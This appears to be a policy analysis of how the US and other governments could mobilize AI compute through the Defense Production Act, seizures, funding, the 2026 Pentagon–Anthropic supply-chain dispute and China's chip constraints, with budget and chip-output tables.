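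The best-known limit on seizures comes from a 1952 Supreme Court case about steel mills. In April of that year, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. His administration admitted that it had not met the conditions of the two laws that allowed seizures, but argued that the president had the power anyway. The Court rejected this argument 6–3, less than eight weeks after the seizure. In a concurring opinion that later courts have often followed, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. If a government seized chips without authority and lost in court as quickly, a 100-day training run started at the seizure would be about half finished by the ruling.

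Congress can also stop a project by not paying for it. The stopgap law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) bars the Pentagon from using stopgap money to start projects that had no funding in 2026 or to raise production rates. A new national AI project would need an exception, a regular budget, or money left over from an earlier law. But Congress can provide money quickly when it wants to, as it did for Covid.

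### What happened when the government ran the railroads

The federal takeover of the railroads is the best example of a large takeover that Congress had authorized in advance. A clause in a 1916 army spending law let the president take over transport in wartime. By late 1917, loaded freight cars were backing up at eastern ports, partly because competing railroads did not share cars and terminals. President Wilson announced the takeover on December 26, and it took effect two days later.

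The government left the railroads' owners with their shares and most managers in their jobs. It sent freight by the best route regardless of whose track it was, pooled cars and repair shops, and cut duplicate passenger trains. These measures got more out of existing equipment, much as pooling the labs' chips would. The government also ordered 100,000 new freight cars, but most arrived after the war ended.

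Congress guaranteed railroad owners their average income from the three years before mid-1917. Costs rose faster than freight rates, and the government had lost more than $1 billion by the time it returned the railroads in March 1920. Basing compensation on past income would not work for a young AI lab, which may have earned no profit in three years and still be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Labs also depend much more than railroads did on a few people who can leave.

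Some later takeovers met more resistance. In 1944 soldiers carried the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward out of his office because he would not cooperate with the seizure of the company.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, threatened to use the DPA against an AI developer to get fewer restrictions on a model it was already using. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

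Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not been written with AI's surveillance capabilities in mind.

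On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the DPA to compel it to comply. Amodei refused on February 26. The Pentagon never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has decided whether a priority order can make a developer change its terms. The government's case would have been uncertain, because Title I mainly makes companies supply what they already sell, and Anthropic did not sell Claude without the restrictions.

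About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. On March 3 he made formal designations under two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these laws, in September 2025. On March 4, one of Hegseth's under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

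Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. The government's lawyers had already given up much of their claim to that authority by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

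Lin did reject Anthropic's argument, based partly on the steel case, that Trump had no power to order agencies to stop using its products. She found that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority.

The other case concerned a 2018 law and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case, weighing financial harm to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On September 25 they upheld the designation 2–1. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop Claude from doing authorized work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

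The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers "any person". The judges also viewed the evidence differently. Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a much weaker reason to punish the company's other customers.

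On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing mainly that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to a rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but the California ruling prevents it from enforcing the wider boycott.

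None of this gave the government any compute. Anthropic estimated that the full set of bans would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, which would have left it less to spend on chips. The government still wanted the company's technology. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling.

### Contracts, shares and licenses

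Ordinary contracts give the government only limited influence over a company of Anthropic's size. The full $200 million would have paid for less than two days of Anthropic's compute at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. A contract can also require better security, but that takes time. Vetting for Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months, and labs that don't yet have a clearance might not get one before a short takeoff ended.

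Shares can give the government votes or a seat on the board. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earth mining company, using Title III. The Congressional Research Service notes that the act doesn't explicitly authorize such purchases. The House bill would permit them but keep the government's stake below 15%.

Licensing rules let the government block an activity by refusing a license. Export control law already lets the Commerce Department require a license to send advanced chips or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration dropped the rule in May. A general requirement to get a license before training models in the United States would probably need a new law.

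Controls on model releases could free some of a lab's chips for research at first, but after a few months the lost revenue would start to limit how many new chips it could buy.

### Which powers add compute

| Power | Legal basis now | How soon it works | Effect on the leading project's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders for cloud capacity | Title I | Weeks | Potentially large, at other users' expense |
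| Priority orders for turbines and transformers | Title I | Months to years | Adds compute where power is the bottleneck |
| Loans, subsidies and purchase guarantees | Title III | Years | Adds compute, within the budget Congress allows |
| Voluntary pooling by labs | Title VII | Months | As much as the labs agree to share |
| Seizure of data centers | Probably a new law | Days, once authorized | Similar to a merger |
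| Shares in a lab | Disputed under Title III | Weeks | None without new money for chips |
| Security rules, licenses and release controls | Contracts, export law, perhaps new laws | Days to years | None directly, and some would slow the lab down |
| Blacklisting a lab | Procurement law | Days | None, and it may cost the lab revenue |

A government in a hurry would probably start with priority orders for cloud capacity and an agreement among the labs, since neither needs a new law as long as Congress keeps renewing Title I. Only new chip and power capacity would raise the country's total compute. Seizure would become a realistic option if Congress passed a clause for data centers similar to the 1916 clause for railroads. Wilson used the railroad clause 16 months after it became law, so a similar one for data centers would be an early sign that a takeover was possible.

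## What the United States and its partners have committed, 2023–2026

From 2023 through 2026, the US government provided about $10 billion a year for AI and chips combined, or roughly 0.03% of GDP, and most of it went to chip factories. Matching Apollo's peak share of GDP would cost twelve times as much. The Pentagon requested a huge increase for 2027, including $46 billion for its own AI infrastructure, but Congress will probably not approve most of that. Among US partners, only the Gulf states are investing a large share of national income in computing power.

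### What counts as a commitment

Governments announce far more than they spend. In the United States, the president first requests money. Congress then authorizes a program, which sets a spending ceiling but provides no money. It appropriates the money, usually in a separate law, and an agency then signs contracts and pays the bills. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $52.7 billion for chips, though it was widely reported as a $280 billion law. Most of the rest was authorizations for research agencies, and Congress later gave them much less. The National Science Foundation, for example, got about $9 billion of the $15.6 billion that the law had authorized for 2024.

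The cost of a commitment also depends on its form. A $1 billion grant costs the government $1 billion, but a $1 billion loan costs much less because most borrowers repay, and Congress budgets only for the expected loss. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) includes $20 billion to back loans by the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend up to $200 billion. Counting the full $200 billion as public spending could overstate the cost tenfold. If the government buys shares instead, it can sell them later. Tax credits don't appear in any appropriation, and many have no cap.

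The Stargate Project is privately funded, but it is easy to miscount as government spending because President Trump presented it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle (Nolan, Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion "immediately". That averages $125 billion a year, or 0.4% of GDP, the same share as Apollo at its peak.

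But none of the $500 billion for Stargate was federal money. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) lists four initial shareholders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Abu Dhabi's was therefore the only government with money in the project. Trump offered to help the companies get electricity and permits.

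### About $10 billion a year

The table adds up federal money for chips and AI in billions of dollars. It leaves out loans, shares, tax relief and drones.

| Fiscal year | Chip factories and chip research | Defense AI | Civilian AI research | Total | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 10 | 0.036% |
| 2024 | 6.3 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 10 | 0.035% |
| 2025 | 6.1 | 1.8 | about 2 | 10 | 0.033% |
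| 2026 | 6.6 | about 2 | about 2 | 11 | 0.033% |
| 2027 (requested) | – | 58.5 | about 3 | 62 | 0.19% |

The chip figures are the yearly amounts in the CHIPS Act. Except for 2026, the defense figures are Pentagon requests. The civilian figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Stanford University's AI Index. The 2026 defense figure and the other civilian figures are my rough estimates. Wider definitions of AI research would add about $1 billion a year, which would barely change the totals. The CHIPS Act also provided $24 billion in fiscal 2022 that companies are still receiving. Spreading the act's full $52.7 billion evenly over five years would raise the totals for 2023 to 2026 by about $4 billion a year. For 2027, I use GDP of $33.3 trillion, which follows from the figures in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

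By January 2025 the Commerce Department had signed contracts for about $33 billion in CHIPS Act grants, which it pays out as companies reach construction and production milestones. A $6.6 billion grant helped pay for TSMC's factories in Arizona, the first of which now makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors. The grants have added to the supply of AI chips, but slowly, and many went to factories that make other kinds of chips.

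### The Pentagon's request for its own compute

The 2027 figure for defense AI comes from MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The figure is broader than those for earlier years because it also includes systems for joint command and control. Most of the increase is the $46 billion for a program called Sovereign AI Infrastructure, which had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

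The Department of War argues that it is wasteful to buy small, disconnected clusters of chips for one office at a time. It wants a shared, government-owned system with regional computing centers in the United States and abroad, a "strategic training core", and containers of chips that troops can take into the field. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for 2027 to build hardened data centers at several sites and fill them with chips. That plan is probably the first installment of the $46 billion effort, which MeriTalk describes as multi-year.

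At Bernstein's price of $32,000 per H100-equivalent, $46 billion would buy about 1.4 million of them, nearly as many as SpaceXAI has in Colossus 2. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, this hardware could perform about 10^28 operations in 100 days, twenty times as many as training Grok 4 took. The program could therefore train a frontier model in principle, but in practice it would get much less out of the money because secure buildings cost more, some of the money would go to contractors' facilities, and the Pentagon plans to spread the chips across many sites.

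The request is also in trouble. All of the $46 billion is in a $350 billion part of the defense budget that the administration wanted Congress to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans controlled both chambers in 2026 but didn't pass it. Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*, reports that House Republicans proposed only $60 billion for defense in July and that the Senate did not vote on a plan before the midterm elections.

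Democrats then won control of Congress and will take over in January. In *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, McDougall (2026) considers a reconciliation bill "likely off the table" and notes that the probable next chair of the House Armed Services Committee has talked about capping defense spending at $1 trillion. The current Republican chair, Mike Rogers, said the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

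Senate appropriators have tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular defense bill. The projects that the Senate Appropriations Committee highlights for this move in *Defense, 2027* include the Golden Dome missile defense system, munitions, drones and F-35 fighters. The committee argues in its explanatory statement that one-time infusions of cash can't achieve lasting progress. That principle conflicts with the plan to fund a program entirely through one such infusion.

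The war with Iran has made military AI harder to fund. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, points out that the White House ordered the military to adopt AI faster in early June, then sent Congress an $87.6 billion emergency request with no dedicated money for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The military buys most of this software from the same accounts that pay for training and maintenance, and the war had drained them. Lackey's company sells such software, so he stands to gain from more funding, but the budget figures support his argument. A military AI project started during a war would have to compete with the war for money.

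Trump's $1.5 trillion defense request for 2027 falls far short of Second World War mobilization as a share of GDP, at about 4.5% compared with 37.8% for defense in 1944. The gap looks smaller in dollars. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Trump just raised the $39 trillion national debt*, quotes the economist Kent Smetters, who puts the 1943 military budget request at about $1.9 trillion in today's money. Only 3% of Trump's request would pay for AI infrastructure.

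### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up science with AI, and compared its urgency with that of the Manhattan Project. The department is building a shared platform of data, models, supercomputers and automated laboratories, and wants to use AI on 26 problems, including fusion energy and nuclear waste. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out in *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* that the Manhattan Project had one goal.

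The difference in money is larger. The department awarded $320 million for the platform and offered another $294 million to research teams, according to IFP. Together these come to about $600 million. A program with the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about 200 times as much in a year. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million of new awards in October, probably from the same $294 million. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year, or about $2 million each on average. The money could help scientists a good deal, but it pays for using AI in research and does little to advance frontier models.

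For 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion to support seven AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. That would buy about 37,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5% of Colossus 2's capacity. Argonne alone plans a machine with 100,000 Blackwell chips, which would cost around $8 billion at the prices companies pay. The government is therefore relying on its partners, Nvidia and Oracle, for most of the hardware. The fact sheet *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) says the program has secured "billions in public-private partnerships", but most of that is companies' money or equipment, not public spending.

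IFP reported that the House had signaled it would not fund the $1.2 billion and that the Senate was still considering it. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has been asking Congress for more money for months, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

According to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil also disputes reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis. Whether or not that happened this year, the 2027 request does look like a transfer. The DOE Office of Science's budget would fall by $1.1 billion, to $7.1 billion, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The programs Gil oversees would together gain only $116 million, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*.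 That is about the difference between the $1.2 billion added for AI and quantum computing and the $1.1 billion taken from the Office of Science. A government that planned to mobilize for AI would presumably add new money.

### Land, shares and tax breaks

The US government can also help AI companies without spending much. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites for private data centers and power plants: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Developers would pay for construction. The military has also offered land, though the House has added language to its defense spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centers on bases, according to Picon (2026) in *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*.

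Land is a small part of a data center's cost, but federal sites could save time if they come with grid connections and faster permits. If the cost of delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate for a 100 MW data center scales with size, opening a 1 GW site a year early would be worth over $5 billion to its owner, more than twice what the government spends on civilian AI research each year. So far this benefit is mostly potential, because a lease adds no compute until someone builds on the land.

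The government paid for its Intel shares with $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips, all of it already promised to the company. The Commerce Department has also agreed to invest up to $150 million of CHIPS Act money in xLight, a startup developing lasers for chip-making machines. Most of the government's other stakes are in mining companies. None of these investments gives the government any AI compute, although xLight could eventually help chipmakers raise output.

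Tax relief is probably the largest public subsidy for American AI data centers, and most of it comes from the states. 10 GW of new data centers would receive about $34 billion in state incentives over their lifetimes, based on Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of typical incentives. That is three times what the federal government provided for AI and chips in 2026. A federal rule that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment immediately would be worth another $6 billion for the same data centers. But states mostly use their incentives to compete with each other for data centers, and companies would have built nearly all of them anyway.

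### Europe and Asia

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to "mobilize" €200 billion. Private investors pledged about €150 billion of this, and €50 billion was to be public money. The public money included €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, which are data centers with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If all five used Blackwell chips, they would have 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total, less than Colossus 2 has now.

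The Commission had received 76 nonbinding expressions of interest in the gigafactories by June 2025. A year later, it had delayed its formal call for proposals and no construction had begun, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The gigafactories might eventually support large training runs, but they have not yet added any compute. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also find that all the major AI data centers in Europe combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic.

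The UK has set aside about £2 billion over four years for its AI plan. It aims to expand its public research computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its largest public research computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips similar to the H100, so the goal implies about 110,000 H100-equivalents. American companies separately announced £31 billion of private investment during Trump's state visit in September 2025.

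Japan plans to provide at least ¥10 trillion ($65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 through subsidies, investments and loan guarantees. Much of it is for factories, including TSMC's plant in Kumamoto and one in Hokkaido where Rapidus, a new company, hopes to make leading-edge chips. If Rapidus succeeds, it could become one of the few alternatives to Taiwan, but it has never mass-produced a chip. As part of a trade deal, Japan has also promised to finance $550 billion of projects in the United States, mostly with loans and guarantees from state institutions. One of the first is a $33 billion gas power project in Ohio that would supply 9.2 GW, largely for data centers. Japanese public finance could therefore contribute more to American compute than the US Energy Department's budget does.

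South Korea tripled its AI budget for 2026 to about ₩10 trillion ($7 billion). The money covers research, training, the use of AI in factories and public services, and chips that universities and companies can share. The government plans to obtain about 50,000 advanced chips by 2028. It has also created a ₩150 trillion fund for strategic industries, but only half of the fund is public money, and most of the fund is not for AI.

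In 2024, India approved about ₹104 billion ($1.2 billion) over five years for its IndiaAI Mission. Private companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the cost when researchers and startups rent them. More than 38,000 chips were available by the end of 2025. The government has spent the money more slowly than planned.

### Why the Gulf funds come closest

Saudi Arabia and the UAE invest oil revenue and other state money through sovereign wealth funds. Unlike an American president, the rulers who control these funds can commit billions of dollars to a data center without asking a legislature. Both countries also have cheap energy and can approve construction quickly. Most importantly, their funds buy data centers and shares in AI developers, while most other governments have put their money into chip factories or research.

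Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 with a reported target of $100 billion in assets. Besides its share of Stargate, MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and belongs to a group that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers for $40 billion. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which plans 1.9 GW of data centers by 2030. At Bernstein's estimate of $35 billion per gigawatt, this would cost about $67 billion.

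*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025, Center for a New American Security) reports that in May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi and on imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. If these were Blackwell chips, a year's imports would equal 1.25 million H100-equivalents and cost about $40 billion, roughly 7% of the UAE's GDP. That is a far larger share of GDP than the United States spent on Apollo. But Reuters reported at the time that G42, the Emirati company building the campus, would get only a fifth of the chips and American companies the rest. Egan also counts over $80 billion in Saudi deals, which are between companies and include investment in both directions.

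Deliveries have been slower than these plans. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain. Each full allotment is equivalent to around 90,000 H100s, about 6% of Colossus 2. The Gulf governments have the money for a large cluster, but they can't decide its size alone because the United States can slow the build-up at any time by withholding export licenses.

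War is another obstacle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe an Iranian drone strike on an Amazon data center and threats against OpenAI's planned site in the UAE. They cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose 19-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of coverage. In their model, the UAE ranks first among ten countries for data center returns, but it would fall to sixth if a war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs.

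The funds also expect to make a profit, and the largest developers use much of the compute they pay for. A Gulf fund that buys shares in OpenAI can help the company train a bigger model, but the fund doesn't gain control of that model. Some of the fund's money probably replaces private investment. A Gulf-financed cluster in Texas has much the same effect on takeoff speed as a bank-financed one.

### How large is the gap?

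The table compares each commitment with the shares of US GDP spent on Apollo at its peak (0.4%) and on defense in 1944 (37.8%). The last two columns show how many times larger each commitment would have to be to match those shares. I spread multi-year plans evenly, over five years for InvestAI and ten for MGX.

| Commitment | Status | Mainly pays for | Per year | Share of own GDP | To match Apollo | To match 1944 |
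|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, fiscal 2026 | Mostly appropriated | Chip factories, research | $11 billion | 0.033% | 12× | 1,100× |
| US, fiscal 2027 | Requested | Military compute and software | $62 billion | 0.19% | 2.1× | 200× |
| US, fiscal 2027, without the $46 billion | Requested | Military software, research | $16 billion | 0.047% | 8.5× | 800× |
| EU, public part of InvestAI | Announced | Data centers, other AI investment | $12 billion | 0.05% | 8× | 760× |
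| UK | Budgeted | Research compute, AI programs | $0.7 billion | 0.016% | 25× | 2,400× |
| Japan | Partly appropriated | Chip factories | $9 billion | 0.22% | 1.8× | 170× |
| South Korea, 2026 | Appropriated | AI adoption, research, shared chips | $7 billion | 0.36% | 1.1× | 105× |
| India | Approved | Rented chips for researchers and startups | $0.2 billion | 0.006% | 67× | 6,300× |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain | Company plan | Data centers | $13 billion | 1.0% | Already 2.5 times Apollo | 38× |
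| UAE, MGX | Fund's target | Data centers, shares in AI developers | $10 billion | 1.7% | Already 4 times Apollo | 22× |

The Saudi and Emirati figures are upper estimates because they include money from private partners and assume the plans succeed. Japan's figure includes loan guarantees and investments, which makes it look larger relative to the American figures.

Share of GDP measures a country's effort, but the compute it can buy depends on how many dollars it spends. South Korea's commitment is almost as large a share of GDP as Apollo was, yet its entire annual AI budget is less than Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Excluding the Gulf and the 2027 requests, the commitments in the table total about $40 billion a year, around 5% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to invest in 2026.

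Very little of that $40 billion buys compute for frontier training. The American and Japanese chip subsidies may increase the supply of AI chips in a few years, but any developer can buy those chips. The British, South Korean and Indian governments are buying or renting clusters that suit researchers and smaller companies, and the largest of these would be less than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. Europe's gigafactories would be somewhat bigger, if the Commission gets them built. The Pentagon's $46 billion request is the only American one large enough to give the government a cluster comparable to today's biggest private one. If Congress funds it, contractors could finish the cluster around 2029, but by then the biggest private cluster would probably be at least ten times larger.

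## China's state-led AI build-up and its chip limit

China is the best current example of a state that has plenty of money for AI but can't buy enough good chips. Its government spends a larger share of national income on AI than the American government does, but US export controls keep the best foreign chips and chipmaking machines out of the country. Huawei, the leading domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

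### How the state moves money into AI

Chinese AI is funded by companies, government budgets, state-owned banks, stock markets, and state-backed venture funds, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. These sources overlap because the state also owns the three big telecom companies. When one of them, such as China Mobile, builds a data center, the spending counts as corporate investment but is partly a government decision.

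The national chip funds, known together as the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47 billion) in 2024. They buy shares in chip factories, equipment makers and memory companies, so their investments take several years to increase the supply of chips.

Government guidance funds work on a larger scale. A ministry or city puts up part of the capital, state companies and private investors add the rest, and managers buy stakes in favored industries. ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the funds' committed capital at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades. That total covers many industries, including electric cars and telecoms, and funds don't always invest what they have committed. If a tenth went to chips and AI, they would get about $6 billion a year.

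Local governments mostly lower companies' running costs. Several cities give small companies vouchers for computing time, and provinces such as Gansu and Guizhou have reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that use Chinese chips.

The largest new sums are for data centers and networks. Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) describes a draft plan to spend 2 trillion yuan over five years, mainly on data centers that China Mobile and China Telecom would run. In July the state planning agency forecast 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mostly from companies, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). In September the industry ministry set out 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure over the same period.

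These three plans overlap, so adding them together would count some money twice. The shares in the last column are rough guesses.

| Channel | Amount | Share likely to reach AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund, 2024 | 344 billion yuan | Almost none directly |
| Guidance funds | 7.7 trillion yuan over two decades | Under 5% |
| National AI fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Some, through the companies it invests in |
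| Bank of China lending program, 2025 | 1 trillion yuan over five years | 10–40% |
| Draft data center plan | 2 trillion yuan over five years | 70–90% |
| Computing networks, 2026–2030 | 4 trillion yuan | 50–75% |
| Information infrastructure, 2026–2030 | 3.8 trillion yuan | 30–60% |

If 80% of the draft plan's money reaches AI compute, that is $47 billion a year, or a little over 0.2% of China's GDP.

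Estimates for 2025 suggest that state-linked spending may already be higher. Bank of America analysts thought AI capital spending might reach 700 billion yuan ($98 billion) that year, according to The Daily Star's *China's slim AI budgets are self-reinforcing*. Tech Wire Asia reported that they expected only 172 billion yuan to come from the big internet companies. The remaining 528 billion, mostly from governments, telecom companies and special-purpose bonds, would be nearly 0.4% of GDP, about the same share as Apollo at its peak. This is an upper estimate, since the telecom companies would have made some of these investments anyway.

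### Is money the limit?

Chinese buyers get much less compute for their money than American ones. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia cost $6.4 billion and has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is $79,000 per H100-equivalent, about two and a half times Bernstein's estimate for Nvidia's Blackwell systems. At Horinger's cost, the 2 trillion yuan would buy 3.7 million H100-equivalents over five years. The four largest American spenders will invest more than twice as much money in 2026 alone.

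Prices for foreign chips also suggest that hardware is scarcer than money. Smuggled Nvidia servers can sell in China for one and a half to two times their original price. DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target midway through its latest round, partly because the high-end Nvidia chips it wanted kept getting more expensive.

The opposing argument is that Chinese companies are short of money as well as chips. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in the second quarter of 2026 while its profit fell 75%, according to Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. The company then sold $10.2 billion of new shares. Big Chinese cloud companies had more room to spend a year earlier, when they were investing 10% of their revenue, compared with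 27% for American ones, according to a UBS estimate cited in Yicai Global's *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely*.

If the United States lifted its chip export controls, money might well become the main limit for Chinese companies, and the state could cover much of the shortfall. For now, extra public money mostly goes to expensive domestic chips or to factories that will make more of them later.

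### What Chinese factories can make

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia responded with weaker chips designed to stay within the limits, and in April 2025 the Trump administration restricted those as well. Controls on chipmaking equipment do more lasting damage. China can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so its leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, has to build up each pattern in several passes on older machines. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

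This method also produces more defective chips. SemiAnalysis calls SMIC's yields poor, especially for large chips such as Huawei's Ascend line. The share of dies (pieces of silicon) that work falls exponentially with their area. If fatal defects averaged one per 400 square millimeters, 37% of dies of that size would work, but only 19% of 665-square-millimeter dies. Huawei's older Ascend 910C uses dies of roughly the larger size, and its new Ascend 950 uses dies of roughly the smaller. Epoch AI thinks Huawei switched to smaller dies mainly to improve yields.

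Memory is a tighter limit than processors. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026:

| Chip | Units | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

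Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 2026 output equals about 23 million. Only one in six Ascend chips will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of this memory before the United States restricted its sale in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share of the stockpile this year.

After that, Huawei depends mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. But with only domestic high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026 and about 1% of Nvidia's output. By then, its weaker processors would limit it as much as the memory shortage, because Nvidia would get nine times as much compute from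 each gigabyte.

Epoch AI's forecast depends on uncertain inputs, and it excludes chips with slower memory, which could add several hundred thousand H100-equivalents a year. But even at the extremes of the forecast's confidence intervals, Nvidia's output is more than 20 times Huawei's.

Huawei's software makes its chips even less useful. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete a run and went back to Nvidia. There has been some progress since. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Chinese labs have to use Huawei's chips, they will find and report the faults in its software, which should help Huawei improve it.

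### Smuggled and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every chip that Chinese companies could use in early 2026:

| Source | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.3 |
| Chinese chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.1 |
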